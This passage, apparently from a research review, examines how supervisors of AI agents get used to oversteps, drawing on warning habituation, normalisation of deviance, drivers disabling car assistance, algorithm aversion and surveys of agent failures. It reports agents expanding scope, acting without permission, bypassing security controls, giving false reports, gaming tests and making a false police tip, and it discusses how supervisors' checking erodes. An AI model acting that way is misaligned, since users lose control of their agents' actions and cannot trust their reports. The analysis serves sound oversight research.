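The published rates aren't enough to settle this, because each action came at nearly the same point for everyone. The airport call was always the first overstep and the insurance the second, and the three evening oversteps always came in the same order. In the group asked to approve every action, approval fell from 88% for the call to 35% for the insurance, perhaps because the first overstep had made people more cautious. Over the evening, approval rose in all three groups, from the public post to the lounge pass to the private messages,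 perhaps because people's resistance was wearing down. Both changes could also have occurred because people liked some of these actions more than others.

Some people may approve almost anything. Among the 34 people who were asked to approve every action, five very different requests (the insurance, the timesheet, the bank records, the lounge pass and the private messages) received 12, 12, 12, 11 and 12 approvals. The counts would probably have varied more if people had decided each case independently, so perhaps about a dozen people approved nearly everything. However, the counts were less uniform in the group with the reviewing model.

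People who said yes throughout would make one approval predict the next, even if the first had no influence on the second. The missing analysis of the 745 decisions would therefore have to estimate how lenient each person was in general, account for how appealing each action was, and then check whether the previous answer still made a difference. The result would be rough, because each person made at most seven decisions.

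The two versions of the day allow a slightly better comparison. One put the afternoon and evening oversteps back to back, while the other placed requested actions between them. If people approved more in the first version, that would suggest that oversteps in quick succession weaken resistance.

The closest evidence that people become stricter comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues. Only a quarter of their questions included unneeded data, yet 79% of participants answered "never share" at least once in those questions, compared with 68% in the other questions. However, participants may have refused only the unneeded items, without becoming stricter about other data.

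A new experiment could show more by controlling the first overstep. The assistant would ask one randomly chosen group to approve an unrequested airport call, and another to approve a call that the task required. Everyone would then get the same insurance request, so any difference in approval would come from the earlier overstep. In a third group, the assistant would make the unrequested call without asking and report it afterwards, to test whether people are stricter about the next overstep when they had no chance to refuse the first.

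## How people get used to repeated warnings and gradual violations

Yan's participants encountered seven oversteps in about 11 minutes, which is too short to show how weeks of oversteps would affect supervisors. Over weeks, supervisors could get used to an agent's unrequested edits in two ways. Some might stop reading the notices because each one resembles the forty before it. Others might read every notice but approve the edits because they compare them with last week's edits instead of with the task. A redesigned notice might get the first group reading again, but it would do little for the second group, who would need a reminder of what the task allowed.

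### Warnings that people stop seeing

When people get used to a warning, their response to it should recover after a break. Most earlier studies of security warnings lasted a single session, so they couldn't show whether a night's rest is enough. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore followed people for days. They start from the theory that the brain forms a model of a warning at the first encounter, unconsciously compares later warnings with it, and pays less attention to them the more closely they match.

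In their first experiment, each of 15 people had a brain scan at the same time of day for five days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, for three seconds at a time, and rated how severe each one was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between showings, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The participants also saw pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones every day. Fatigue would weaken responses to the new pictures too, so the researchers could use them to distinguish it from habituation.

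Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings reappeared within a session. People's eyes also stopped at fewer points, averaging 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the number of stops fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or about 0.76 between the first showing and the fourth. After a night without warnings, it rose by 0.37, roughly half of that drop.

Changing the warnings slowed the loss within a session by about a third but did not improve overnight recovery. Vance and colleagues also report that recovery shrank over the week, but the evidence is weak. The trend did not appear in the brain data, and the test statistic for the eye data corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10.

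People may look at a familiar warning for less time and still respond correctly, so the researchers ran a second experiment to measure behaviour. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to visit an app store that the researchers had secretly built, where they installed and ranked three little-known apps. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The students were told to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these four permissions and knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

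The students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, and 37% of the warnings included a forbidden permission. At the start, they rejected 87% of the forbidden requests. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. In the researchers' model, each additional warning reduced the odds of a rejection by about 2.7% with the unchanging design and 1.2% with the changing one. A drop that small is hardly noticeable, but each student saw about 70 warnings. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejecting the next dangerous app, though this was significant only on a one-sided test.

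None of the apps did any harm, so the students may have correctly learned that the warnings didn't predict harm. Vance and colleagues answer that the students with changing warnings had the same harmless experience and still rejected most of the dangerous apps. If so, the lack of harm explains at most 11 points of the 32-point fall among the other students, and the remaining 21 points depend on how the warnings looked. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a warning that looks new may also seem untested. Convenience may also have mattered, since a student who rejected an app had to find another.

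The paper does not report how often students rejected apps with acceptable permissions, so readers cannot tell whether sensitivity fell or the threshold rose. In a survey at the end, students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 and about the others at 2.0. If they had come to regard the forbidden permissions as normal, they would probably have rated their concern lower, so they seem to have kept their standard but stopped applying it.

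The falling catch rates of Claude Code's testers suggest that permission prompts for agents have the same weakness, and these prompts can arrive much faster than five a day. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw a rapid series of identical message boxes, and only 14% noticed immediately when the text changed. Varying how prompts look, or showing fewer of them, is therefore worth trying. But when an agent oversteps without asking, there is no prompt to change. The nearest equivalent would be a list of changes that makes edits outside the task look different from the rest.

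### Estimates that crept upwards

Someone who reads every notice can still misjudge violations if their idea of what is acceptable shifts. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four experiments on this. Bazerman no longer stands by the paper, so its numbers are best read as a record of what it claimed.

Participants played auditors. In each of 16 rounds, they saw a photograph of a jar of pennies and someone's estimate of the money in it. To approve the estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. The jars always held about $10. In one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. In the other, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates, all about 40% too high.

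| Study | How auditors earned money | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (76 people) | 4% of each approved estimate, with a small risk of a $5 fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (74 people) | As in study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3 (73 people) | As in study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3 (75 people) | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 (65 people) | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

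Greed alone could not explain this pattern. Approving a $14 estimate earned an auditor 56 cents but carried a one-in-ten chance of the fine, an average loss of 50 cents. The gap between the groups also remained both when auditors earned nothing for approving estimates and when they earned money only for being right.

The proposed explanation is that people judge each action against the previous one. A rise of 40 cents looks acceptable beside the last estimate, and the total drift goes unnoticed, much as people miss slow changes in a picture. In the second study, participants made their own estimates after 12 rounds. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others, so the drift had apparently raised their estimates, though nowhere near $14. In the third study, the gradual group decided faster (5.6 seconds against 7.4) and completed fewer word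 fragments with words about dishonesty, such as "fraud" for "F R _ _ _". Gino and Bazerman took this to mean that fewer of them were thinking about ethics.

Even if the results are accurate, the experiments don't separate the effect of gradual change from that of repetition. The gradually rising estimates passed the 10% limit in round 4, so the group that saw them had judged seven excessive estimates before round 11, while the sudden-jump group had judged none. Repetition alone could increase approval. In the first study, approval in the sudden-jump group rose from 3% in round 11 to 37% in round 16, although the estimates had stopped rising. A fair test would show both groups the same number of excessive estimates before comparing their approval rates.

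### How much weight the result can bear

Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after findings of misconduct in papers other than *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. Researchers who had published with her set up a website, Many Co-Authors, to record where the data in their joint papers came from. Its page on *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that her co-author Max Bazerman never had the raw data and cannot reproduce the results. In February 2025, Bazerman added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original result. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims".

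With no available data and no successful replication, the paper is not evidence that supervisors are more likely to let gradual oversteps pass than sudden ones, though it offers a hypothesis and a study design that others could reuse. One failed replication does not prove that the effect is absent, and Bazerman's statement gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference. *A post mortem on the Gino case* (2025) quotes Zoé Ziani, who repeated the first study of another Gino paper, from 2014, with the original materials. She failed to get the original result and found serious anomalies in the data.

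Research on people's own dishonesty is also inconclusive. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people whose opportunities to cheat started small and grew cheated at twice the rate of others. Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports evidence from four experiments against the idea that people slide gradually into corruption. Neither set of results transfers easily to supervision, because cheating is different from overlooking someone else's cheating.

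### Normalisation of deviance

The idea of a moving standard also comes from the history of the space shuttle. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch Challenger on January 28, 1986, when a seal in one of its booster rockets failed and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had damaged such seals, called O-rings, on earlier flights. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttles came back safely, and engineers judged the damage they had seen to be an acceptable risk. They then used that level of damage as the baseline for judging the next flight.

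Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Orange Pill Wiki's *Normalization of Deviance* summarises her account as an accumulation of small accommodations that each seemed reasonable at the time. Unlike the auditors with their jars, the engineers had noticed the damage and discussed it, so a more eye-catching report would not have been enough. They needed to compare each flight with the original design as well as with the previous flight.

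Challenger is a single case, and researchers study it because it ended in disaster. Many other organisations must have relaxed a standard after repeated departures from it did no harm, and then had no disaster, but such cases are rarely investigated. Challenger is therefore evidence of how a standard can shift, but not of how often such shifts end badly.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in Embrace The Red's 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He uses the term for gradual, systemic over-reliance on language model output, especially in agents. He argues that language models are unreliable components that the rest of a system should not trust, and that companies are quietly coming to treat the warning signs as normal. Shostack (2026), in *Secure By Design roundup*, endorses the essay and quotes its claim that "we can observe the drift of normalization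 occurring in real-time". Willison, in a piece also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, connects the idea to his own worry about prompt injection, in which hostile text tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. He asks whether anyone will care about this weakness while it has caused no headline-grabbing economic harm.

Rehberger's essay is an argument by analogy, but the analogy fits minor overreach well. An unrequested edit resembles a damaged O-ring on a shuttle that landed safely. In both cases, something happened that the plan did not allow for, someone looked at it, and nothing bad followed. If the user then treats an edit to one extra file as normal, editing two is only a small step further. NASA kept records of each flight that investigators could read later, but most people who use an agent don't write down what they originally allowed or what they have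 since let pass, so they would have trouble noticing that their standard had moved.

### When relaxing is sound

A supervisor who checks less after many harmless oversteps may have learned from experience. It makes sense to inspect a tool less closely once it has proved reliable. Vance and colleagues accept that some people consciously decide to ignore security warnings, and they cite a 2009 paper by Cormac Herley, who calls this a "rational rejection of security advice" in the title.

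*Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* compares two statements by Willison. In the earlier one, he said he would not commit code that he couldn't explain to somebody else. About a year later, he wrote that he had stopped checking all of the code his agents produced, including code for production use, because the agents had improved. This could be normalisation of deviance or a reasonable response to better agents, and his behaviour would look the same in both cases. Which one it is depends on how much he can infer from his experience about the harm he is no longer checking for.

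Suppose an agent has overstepped 50 times, and the user noticed every case and none did harm. Suppose also that each overstep has the same chance of doing harm, independently of the others. The table gives the probability that all 50 would be harmless for different rates of harm.

| Harm follows one overstep in | Chance that 50 in a row are harmless |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 100 | 61% |
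| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% |

The record almost rules out frequent harm. If one overstep in 17 did harm, a clean run of 50 would still happen about 5% of the time, so one in 17 is roughly the highest plausible rate. Suppose a check takes one minute and a small harm, such as a garbled comment, takes 15 minutes to repair. Even at that rate, repairs would average about 53 seconds per unchecked overstep, which is less than the time a check takes, so this user is right to relax about small harms.

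The answer is different when the harm is serious. Suppose an overstep deletes the only copy of some data, and 200 hours of work, or 12,000 minutes, are lost. If a one-minute check would prevent the loss, checking is worthwhile whenever more than one overstep in 12,000 would cause it. The user can't tell from the clean record whether the agent's rate is above or below that threshold, because 50 harmless oversteps are almost certain either way.

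A record of 50 harmless oversteps should barely change a user's estimate of the risk. A user might start out thinking it equally likely that the agent does serious harm once in 1,000 oversteps or once in 100,000. After 50 harmless ones, the probability of the higher rate has fallen only from 50% to 49%. The expected loss from an unchecked overstep is still about six minutes, while the check takes one minute. To rule out a serious-harm rate of one in 12,000 with the same 95% confidence, the user would need about 36,000 harmless oversteps in a row, which would take more than 70 years at two per working day.

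The calculation also makes the record look more reassuring than it is, because it treats all oversteps as alike. If the 50 were edits to comments, they are good evidence about edits to comments but hardly any evidence about deletions, payments or messages to strangers. A user can reasonably stop checking the comments and keep checking the deletions. Challenger's engineers had a similar problem with the seals. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the shuttle launched in weather 15°F colder than any previous launch. An agent's record can lose its relevance in the same way when the user gives the agent a new kind of task or its maker replaces the underlying model.

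Some harm also takes a long time to discover. The Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip only after 81 days, and until then the agent's supervisor could have counted it as harmless. A record of 50 oversteps from the past week may therefore include some that caused harm nobody has found yet.

Users can guard against gradually lowering their standards by deciding in advance what evidence would justify fewer checks. For example, a user might decide to stop checking edits to comments after 50 harmless ones, but keep checking everything else. If the agent then oversteps by changing a settings file, that rule still requires a check, whereas a user who decides case by case may see the change as only slightly larger than the last edit.

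## Drivers who switch off assistance that intervenes when it should not

People who tire of an agent's oversteps can also stop using it, and some of the best evidence on that choice comes from cars. Lane-keeping assistance steers a car back when it seems to be drifting out of its lane, and automatic emergency braking brakes when a collision seems close. When these systems make a mistake, they take an unwanted action, such as tugging the wheel or slowing the car suddenly, whereas a bedside monitor's false alarm is only a noise. Most of these unwanted actions do no harm, like most minor oversteps by an agent, but a driver feels them at once, while a supervisor may not notice an agent's extra edit.

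### How many drivers switch the systems off

In 2016, Ian Reagan and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, checked the settings in cars that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, DC, for servicing, rather than asking drivers what they do. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars, but lane systems were on in only 51%. In IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, Reagan explains that lane alerts can go off fairly often in regular driving when there is no imminent danger. For instance, many drivers change lanes without signalling, which sets off the alert.

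Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, repeated the study with 2,384 cars from six manufacturers and found lane systems switched on in 87% of them. About two thirds of these cars were Mazdas or Volvos, whose owners rarely switch the systems off, so part of the rise comes from the mix of brands. But use also rose among Fords, Hondas and Volvos, which were in both studies. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* attributes the rise to carmakers making the alerts less annoying.

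Emergency braking was still on in 93% of cars, but this figure covers only the 293 cars with a setting that let the driver turn it off and keep it off.

Surveys suggest that many drivers turn assistance off at least some of the time. Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports a January 2025 survey of 1,561 UK car owners, in which 42% of users said they did this with lane keeping and 34% with emergency braking. Half of those who turned off lane keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% of German truck drivers turn off lane keeping.

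A car dealership group commissioned a survey of 1,350 UK motorists in summer 2026, which produced lower figures. Carscoops reports that nearly 18% avoided lane keeping and 21.3% disabled emergency braking outright, many of them complaining that the systems were too aggressive. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap for lane keeping. The Which? figure includes drivers who turn it off for roadworks and back on afterwards, which is a sensible adjustment rather than disuse.

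Finding a setting off doesn't prove that the driver rejected it. Cox and colleagues found audible speed warnings switched on in only 14% of the cars that had them. But the manual for one Mazda model indicates that the warning is off when the car leaves the factory, so many owners may never have heard it.

### Which interventions drivers tolerate

If drivers disliked every system that takes control, they would use lane systems that steer less than those that only warn. The dealership studies found the opposite:

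| Design | Compared with | How much more likely to be on | Year observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers the car back | Only warns | 35% | 2016 |
| Steers the car back | Only warns | 54% | 2023 |
| Warns by vibration | Warns by beeping | 16% | 2016 |
| Off switch in a menu | Off switch on a button | 15% | 2023 |

The 54% is uncertain because only 22 cars in the 2023 sample had a system that could only warn. Still, 76% of drivers who had both functions kept the steering correction on, and only 11% chose the warning alone. A steering correction deals with any problem itself, whereas a warning leaves the driver to respond.

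How a car steers also seems to affect whether drivers keep the assistance on. Automotive Fleet describes an IIHS track test in which a Volvo S90 and a Chevrolet Malibu steered earlier and more gently than a Honda Accord and a Ford Fusion. The Volvo and the Malibu prevented at least 80% of the large lane crossings, and the other two prevented fewer than 20%. Cox and colleagues cite related work in which the systems drivers used most intervened earlier and prevented more drifts. The pattern suggests that people tolerate frequent small corrections more readily than late, abrupt ones, although owners of different cars also differ in other ways.

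In 2016, the Volvo XC90's lane-keeping system was on in 86% of cars, and turning it off took several steps. This result is harder to interpret because drivers may have liked the system, or may have disliked it too little to search the menu. Making a feature harder to turn off can preserve its safety benefit without increasing drivers' trust in it.

### Braking for nothing

Unexpected braking is more alarming than a tug on the wheel. In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after 354 complaints, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). Drivers using cruise control or the more advanced Autopilot said their cars had slowed suddenly on clear roads, a problem that became known as phantom braking.

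NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no crashes. It closed its inquiry in June 2026 without requiring any action, citing the low hazard, but did not rule out a defect.

Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, which may explain the decline. But reports would also have fallen if drivers had got used to the braking, stopped using cruise control or seen no point in complaining again. NHTSA's document describes what drivers did when the car braked, but not whether they used the system on their next trip.

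Honda's emergency braking has a worse record. NHTSA received 1,294 complaints that it had activated for no reason in CR-V and Accord cars, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Many owners said their dealer had called this normal operation. Owners who are told that can expect it to happen again, so they have a good reason to look for a way to turn the system off. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* describes a second inquiry, which covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports and three crashes.

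Unwanted braking might keep drivers alert, but in a driving simulator experiment it prepared them less well for a later failure than missed hazards did. One of Which?'s car experts, who drove 11 cars in three months, thought that even mistaken interventions "force you to drive consciously". In the experiment, each participant had nine encounters with automatic braking, which worked perfectly for one group, missed hazards for another and braked needlessly for a third. The system then failed to detect a pedestrian, and the group that had experienced misses was better at avoiding the pedestrian than both other groups.

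This fits the training experiments by Bahner and colleagues, in which people became alert mainly to the type of failure they had seen. A driver whose car brakes too often learns to keep a foot near the accelerator but does not learn to watch for hazards the car misses.

### When switching off is reasonable

Switching off removes the annoyance but also the protection. It becomes reasonable when unwanted interventions are more frequent than

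break-even rate = (yearly chance of a crash × share the system prevents × cost of a crash) ÷ cost of one unwanted intervention

Wakeman (2025) reports that emergency braking reduces front-to-rear crashes by 50%. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose a driver without the system would run into another car once in 50 years, at a cost of $10,000. The system is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $100 a year. If the driver would pay $2 to avoid each needless braking, switching the system off makes sense only if it brakes needlessly more than 50 times a year, or about once a week.

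The answer changes quickly if needless braking can itself cause a crash:

| Needless brakings that cause a $10,000 crash | Average cost of each braking | Break-even rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3 | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $12 | 8 |

The Tesla reports suggest that the last row is too pessimistic for slowdowns of that kind. None of the roughly 25,900 reported events involved a crash, so the crash risk per event is probably below one in 8,600. The Honda complaints can't be used to estimate this risk, because people who have crashed are much more likely to complain than people who were only startled.

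Lane departure warnings prevent fewer crashes than they could, partly because many drivers switch them off. IIHS found that they reduced relevant crashes by 11% across all cars equipped with them, including those with the warning off. If the warning was on in 51% of those cars, as in the 2016 observations, the reduction for drivers who used it would be about 22% (0.11 ÷ 0.51). At the 87% use found in 2023, the same warning would prevent about 19% of these crashes instead of 11%. This assumes that drivers who switch the warning off would benefit as much as the rest.

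Suppose a driver without the warning would have such a crash once in 200 years, at a cost of $20,000. The warning is then worth $22 a year. If avoiding each needless beep is worth 10 cents, the driver breaks even at 220 needless beeps a year, or about four a week. Someone who gets one on every commute can reasonably turn the warning off. Most people keep emergency braking on and many silenced the early lane warnings, which may show fairly good judgement.

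Drivers have little chance to check that judgement by experience, though, because in the example emergency braking prevents one crash per century of driving, while the annoyance may come every week. The calculation also counts only the effects on the driver. People in the car ahead benefit from the braking too, and if their losses in a crash are as large as the driver's, the benefit doubles and so does the break-even rate.

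### Seeing a forecasting model make mistakes

Laboratory experiments can show whether people abandon a useful system because they saw it fail. In the first study in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using data from their applications. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Those who saw or made forecasts also saw the correct answers. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten forecasts would depend on the model's accuracy or their own.

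People who had seen the model perform chose it less often, although it was the better forecaster. The same happened when people predicted how many airline passengers each US state had, and when they chose between the model and another person. The drops in this table compare people who had seen both forecasters with people who had not seen the model. These figures are the largest drops consistent with the paper's test statistics, and the true drops are probably slightly smaller.

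| Study | People | Alternative to the model | Average error, model and human | Drop in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | 361 | Own forecasts | 23.1 and 26.7 percentiles | 41 points |
| Airline passengers | 410 | Own forecasts | 4.3 and 8.5 ranks | 13 points |
| Airline passengers, repeated | 1,036 | Own forecasts | 4.4 and 8.3 ranks | 16 points |
| Business students | 354 | Another person's forecasts | 23.1 and 26.7 percentiles | 24 points |

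The drop was smallest where the model most clearly outperformed people, with about half their error. People may forgive errors more easily when the benefit is obvious, although the airline studies also differed in recruiting participants online instead of in a laboratory. After getting weaker results in similar earlier studies, the researchers ran the larger airline study to check whether the first result was due to chance.

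Most people who saw both forecasters (83%) saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen the model forecast. In the smaller airline study, this difference could have been due to chance. People's ratings suggest that they turned away from the model because they lost confidence in it. In the first study, those who had seen neither forecaster rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, and those who had seen both rated it at 2.63. Confidence in their own forecasts barely differed (2.70 and 2.66), although their errors were larger than the model's.

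*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This and the 2015 paper's finding can both be true, because the 2015 paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. Logg, Minson and Moore note that others have miscited it as being about how often people use algorithms in general. In the 2015 experiments too, people who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in human forecasts.

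### A little control over the forecast

Dietvorst and colleagues then looked for a way to keep people using the model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they told participants the model's average error and let them choose between its forecasts and their own. Some participants could use the model's forecasts only unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

| Task | People | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose it when they could make limited changes |
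|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores | 288 | 32% | 73% (any change to 10 of 20 forecasts), 76% (up to 10 percentiles on each) |
| Airline passengers | 1,040 | 47% | 77% (any change to 10 of 20 forecasts), 75% (up to 5 ranks on each) |
| Students' test scores | 816 | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |

Letting people change each forecast by up to 2 percentiles worked about as well as letting them change it by up to 10. People also made smaller changes than they were allowed to. In the airline task, people who could freely change ten forecasts made large changes, which is partly why they did no better than people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use the model at all. Small adjustments kept the final forecasts close to those of the model, which forecast better than people did.

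Participants in these three experiments chose before they had used the model, so the results don't show that control makes people willing to use a model again after a bad experience. A fourth experiment, with 818 people, comes closer to testing this. Participants made ten forecasts, with or without the power to adjust the model, then learned how they had done and chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more tolerant of errors and more willing to use it again.

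Drivers already have some control, since they can hold the wheel against a steering correction or press the accelerator when the car slows. Many still switch the systems off, perhaps because they can resist only after the car has acted, whereas the forecasters changed a number before it took effect.

### Giving up the agent or one of its powers

Evidence from cars suggests that annoyance often stays with the feature that caused it. In 2016, lane systems were off in about half the cars, but few drivers had turned off crash prevention. However, Cox and colleagues found that cars with the lane system on were nearly twice as likely to have the speed warning on. Distrust may have spread from one system to another, or some owners may simply dislike assistance. A 75-year-old woman told Which? that she had seriously considered buying an old car without any of the technology after hers had swerved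 unexpectedly.

Users can't switch off an agent's overreach separately. They can't block unrequested edits and keep the requested ones, for example, because the agent uses the same tools for both. The closest they can get is to remove the agent's ability to do something altogether, such as delete files or spend money.

Suppose an agent saves 30 minutes per task and oversteps in one task in five, and each overstep takes five minutes to fix. Fixing oversteps then takes an average of one minute per task, so the supervisor would lose time by giving up the agent. But if more than about one overstep in 83 also destroys 200 hours of work, the agent loses more time than it saves, and giving it up becomes reasonable. A record of 50 harmless oversteps isn't enough to rule out a rate that high.

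Suppose that all those large losses come from deletions, and that letting the agent delete files saves only one minute per task. Removing that ability is worthwhile if more than one overstep in 2,400 causes such a loss. Users should therefore be willing to restrict an agent at a much lower risk than would justify abandoning it. If its maker offers no way to restrict it, some users will abandon an agent worth keeping, and others will keep one with permissions it should not have.

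Giving users slight control might prevent some of this, most plausibly if they can change an action before the agent takes it. For example, an agent could show a draft message and let the user remove recipients. An undo button seems less promising because, like the driver's accelerator, it only helps after the system has acted. But none of these experiments involved an agent that exceeded its task, and people may forgive a wrong forecast more readily than an agent that ignores their wishes. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study preferred an agent that asked first even if it did less, which gives some reason to expect this.

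Giving people some control over an agent can keep them using it without making it safer. In one experiment, people who could change each of a model's test-score forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed it by 1.33 on average, while the model was off by 17.5. This did little harm because the model still forecast better than they did. But an agent that lets its user choose the wording of an email, and not whether to send it, could keep the user just as content while it continues to overstep.

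## Experienced users who watch their agents closely

Many people who keep using a troublesome agent check nearly everything it does. One Reddit user described babysitting an agent because it strayed from requests so often that the work took several times longer than doing it by hand. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) open *Babysitting AI Agents* with this complaint. They used Reddit posts to list the ways agents fail users, then surveyed 73 people, most of them daily agent users, about how they had responded or would respond to such failures.

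### What users complain about

The 163,487 posts came from eight Reddit communities and dated from January 2025 to June 2026. Mittal and colleagues listed the types of failure they found in 120 posts, then had a language model search for types they had missed, which brought the list to 23. A failure counted only if the agent had carried out the task in a way the user did not expect, so code that just didn't work was excluded. A model then sorted all the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them.

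In 7.5% of these failures, the agent acted on things outside its task (unsanctioned scope expansion), and in 4.2% it took a consequential action without asking. Bypassing a security control, stepping outside an assigned role and giving helper agents too much power also count as overreach but were rarer. These five kinds of overreach make up 14.4% of the failures in total.

The true share of overreach is probably higher, because some of it ended up in other categories. Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of failures, and departures from an agreed plan made up 11.5%. In one case of ignored instructions, a user told the agent to fix two errors and touch no other files, and it rewrote large parts of the project. Only 1.2% of failures were complaints that an agent had asked for permission unnecessarily, though people who approve permission prompts without reading them have little reason to post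 about those prompts.

These figures measure complaints rather than how often failures happen. Survey participants were no more likely to have experienced the kinds of failure that were common on Reddit than the other kinds (correlation 0.03). Participants' memories were also a poor guide. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure when asked to recall a time an agent had let them down. Thirteen of the 16 people later asked about excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A user who judges an agent from memory will probably forget many of its oversteps.

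### Serious failures that are hard to notice

In the main part of the survey, each participant read short scenarios about five kinds of failure, and 14 to 17 people rated each kind. They used five-point scales to rate how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice and how willing they would be to delegate similar tasks afterwards. People who had experienced the failure rated their own case, while the others imagined it happening to them.

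People tended to rate the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (correlation −0.61). The serious failures rated hard to notice included acting without asking, bypassing security controls and giving helper agents too much power. If these ratings are right, the oversteps that supervisors notice, and that might keep them alert, are mostly mild.

Part of this correlation may come from who did the rating, though. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who could only imagine it did. A rare failure could therefore seem more serious and harder to notice simply because few of its raters had experienced it. For example, 17 people rated agents bypassing security controls, but only 5 had seen it happen. Some of the other 12 may have reported no experience of it because they didn't notice when their agents did it.

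### Delegating again after a failure

Mittal and colleagues found that willingness to delegate again differed between kinds of failure. They single out only the bypassing of security controls, which scored 2.14 out of 5, about 0.9 points below the rest. They report no such drop for scope expansion or acting without asking, but the survey had so few ratings of each kind that it could have missed a moderate effect.

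Having experienced a failure made a clearer difference. People who had were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again than people who thought the failure plausible but had not experienced it. This seems to contradict algorithm aversion, in which people avoid a model after seeing it make mistakes. Mittal and colleagues compare this result to a known pattern in risky choices, where people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn of it from experience.

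Other explanations are less reassuring. The survey recruited frequent users, so it left out anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure. The written scenarios may also have described worse failures than the experienced participants had been through. People who had got used to a failure would also give the same answers as people who had learned to handle it.

Participants also described what they changed or would change after a failure. Mittal and colleagues sorted these longer-term changes into new instructions, new permissions, more checking and a small number of other changes. As responses to overreach, new instructions and permissions set tighter limits on the agent, and more checking means watching it more closely.

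Among people who had experienced the failures, new instructions were the most common change, at 36%. Failures involving an agent's autonomy, which include overreach, tended to lead to new permissions, while false reports and gaming of tests led to more checking. People with experience of a failure more often changed their instructions or checked more, and were less likely to change permissions than people who had only imagined one. Permissions may be harder to set than they sound, as Yan's participants found when they chose "ask" for most of their rules.

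After an agent overstepped, one participant discarded all its changes and made the fix by hand. From then on, they stated the limits of each task explicitly and read the full list of changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. They had clearly stopped relying on an agent's silence, in Meyer's sense. Yet they rated the failure as only slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again. Minor overreach can evidently create a lot of extra work for people without seeming serious to them.

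Withdrawal is the hardest response to detect in this survey because nobody followed the participants to see whether they used their agents less. Redoing a fix by hand is withdrawal for a single task, and a low score for willingness to delegate suggests a longer withdrawal.

### Good work that the user had not approved

Even when an agent does a task well, its user may wish it had asked first. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret, meaning regret that the agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised. They studied it in 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, change files and run commands on the user's computer.

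Each student did five tasks with OpenClaw in a session of about 45 minutes and rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5 after each task. The documents were invented and the emails came from a test account.

| Task, in order | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
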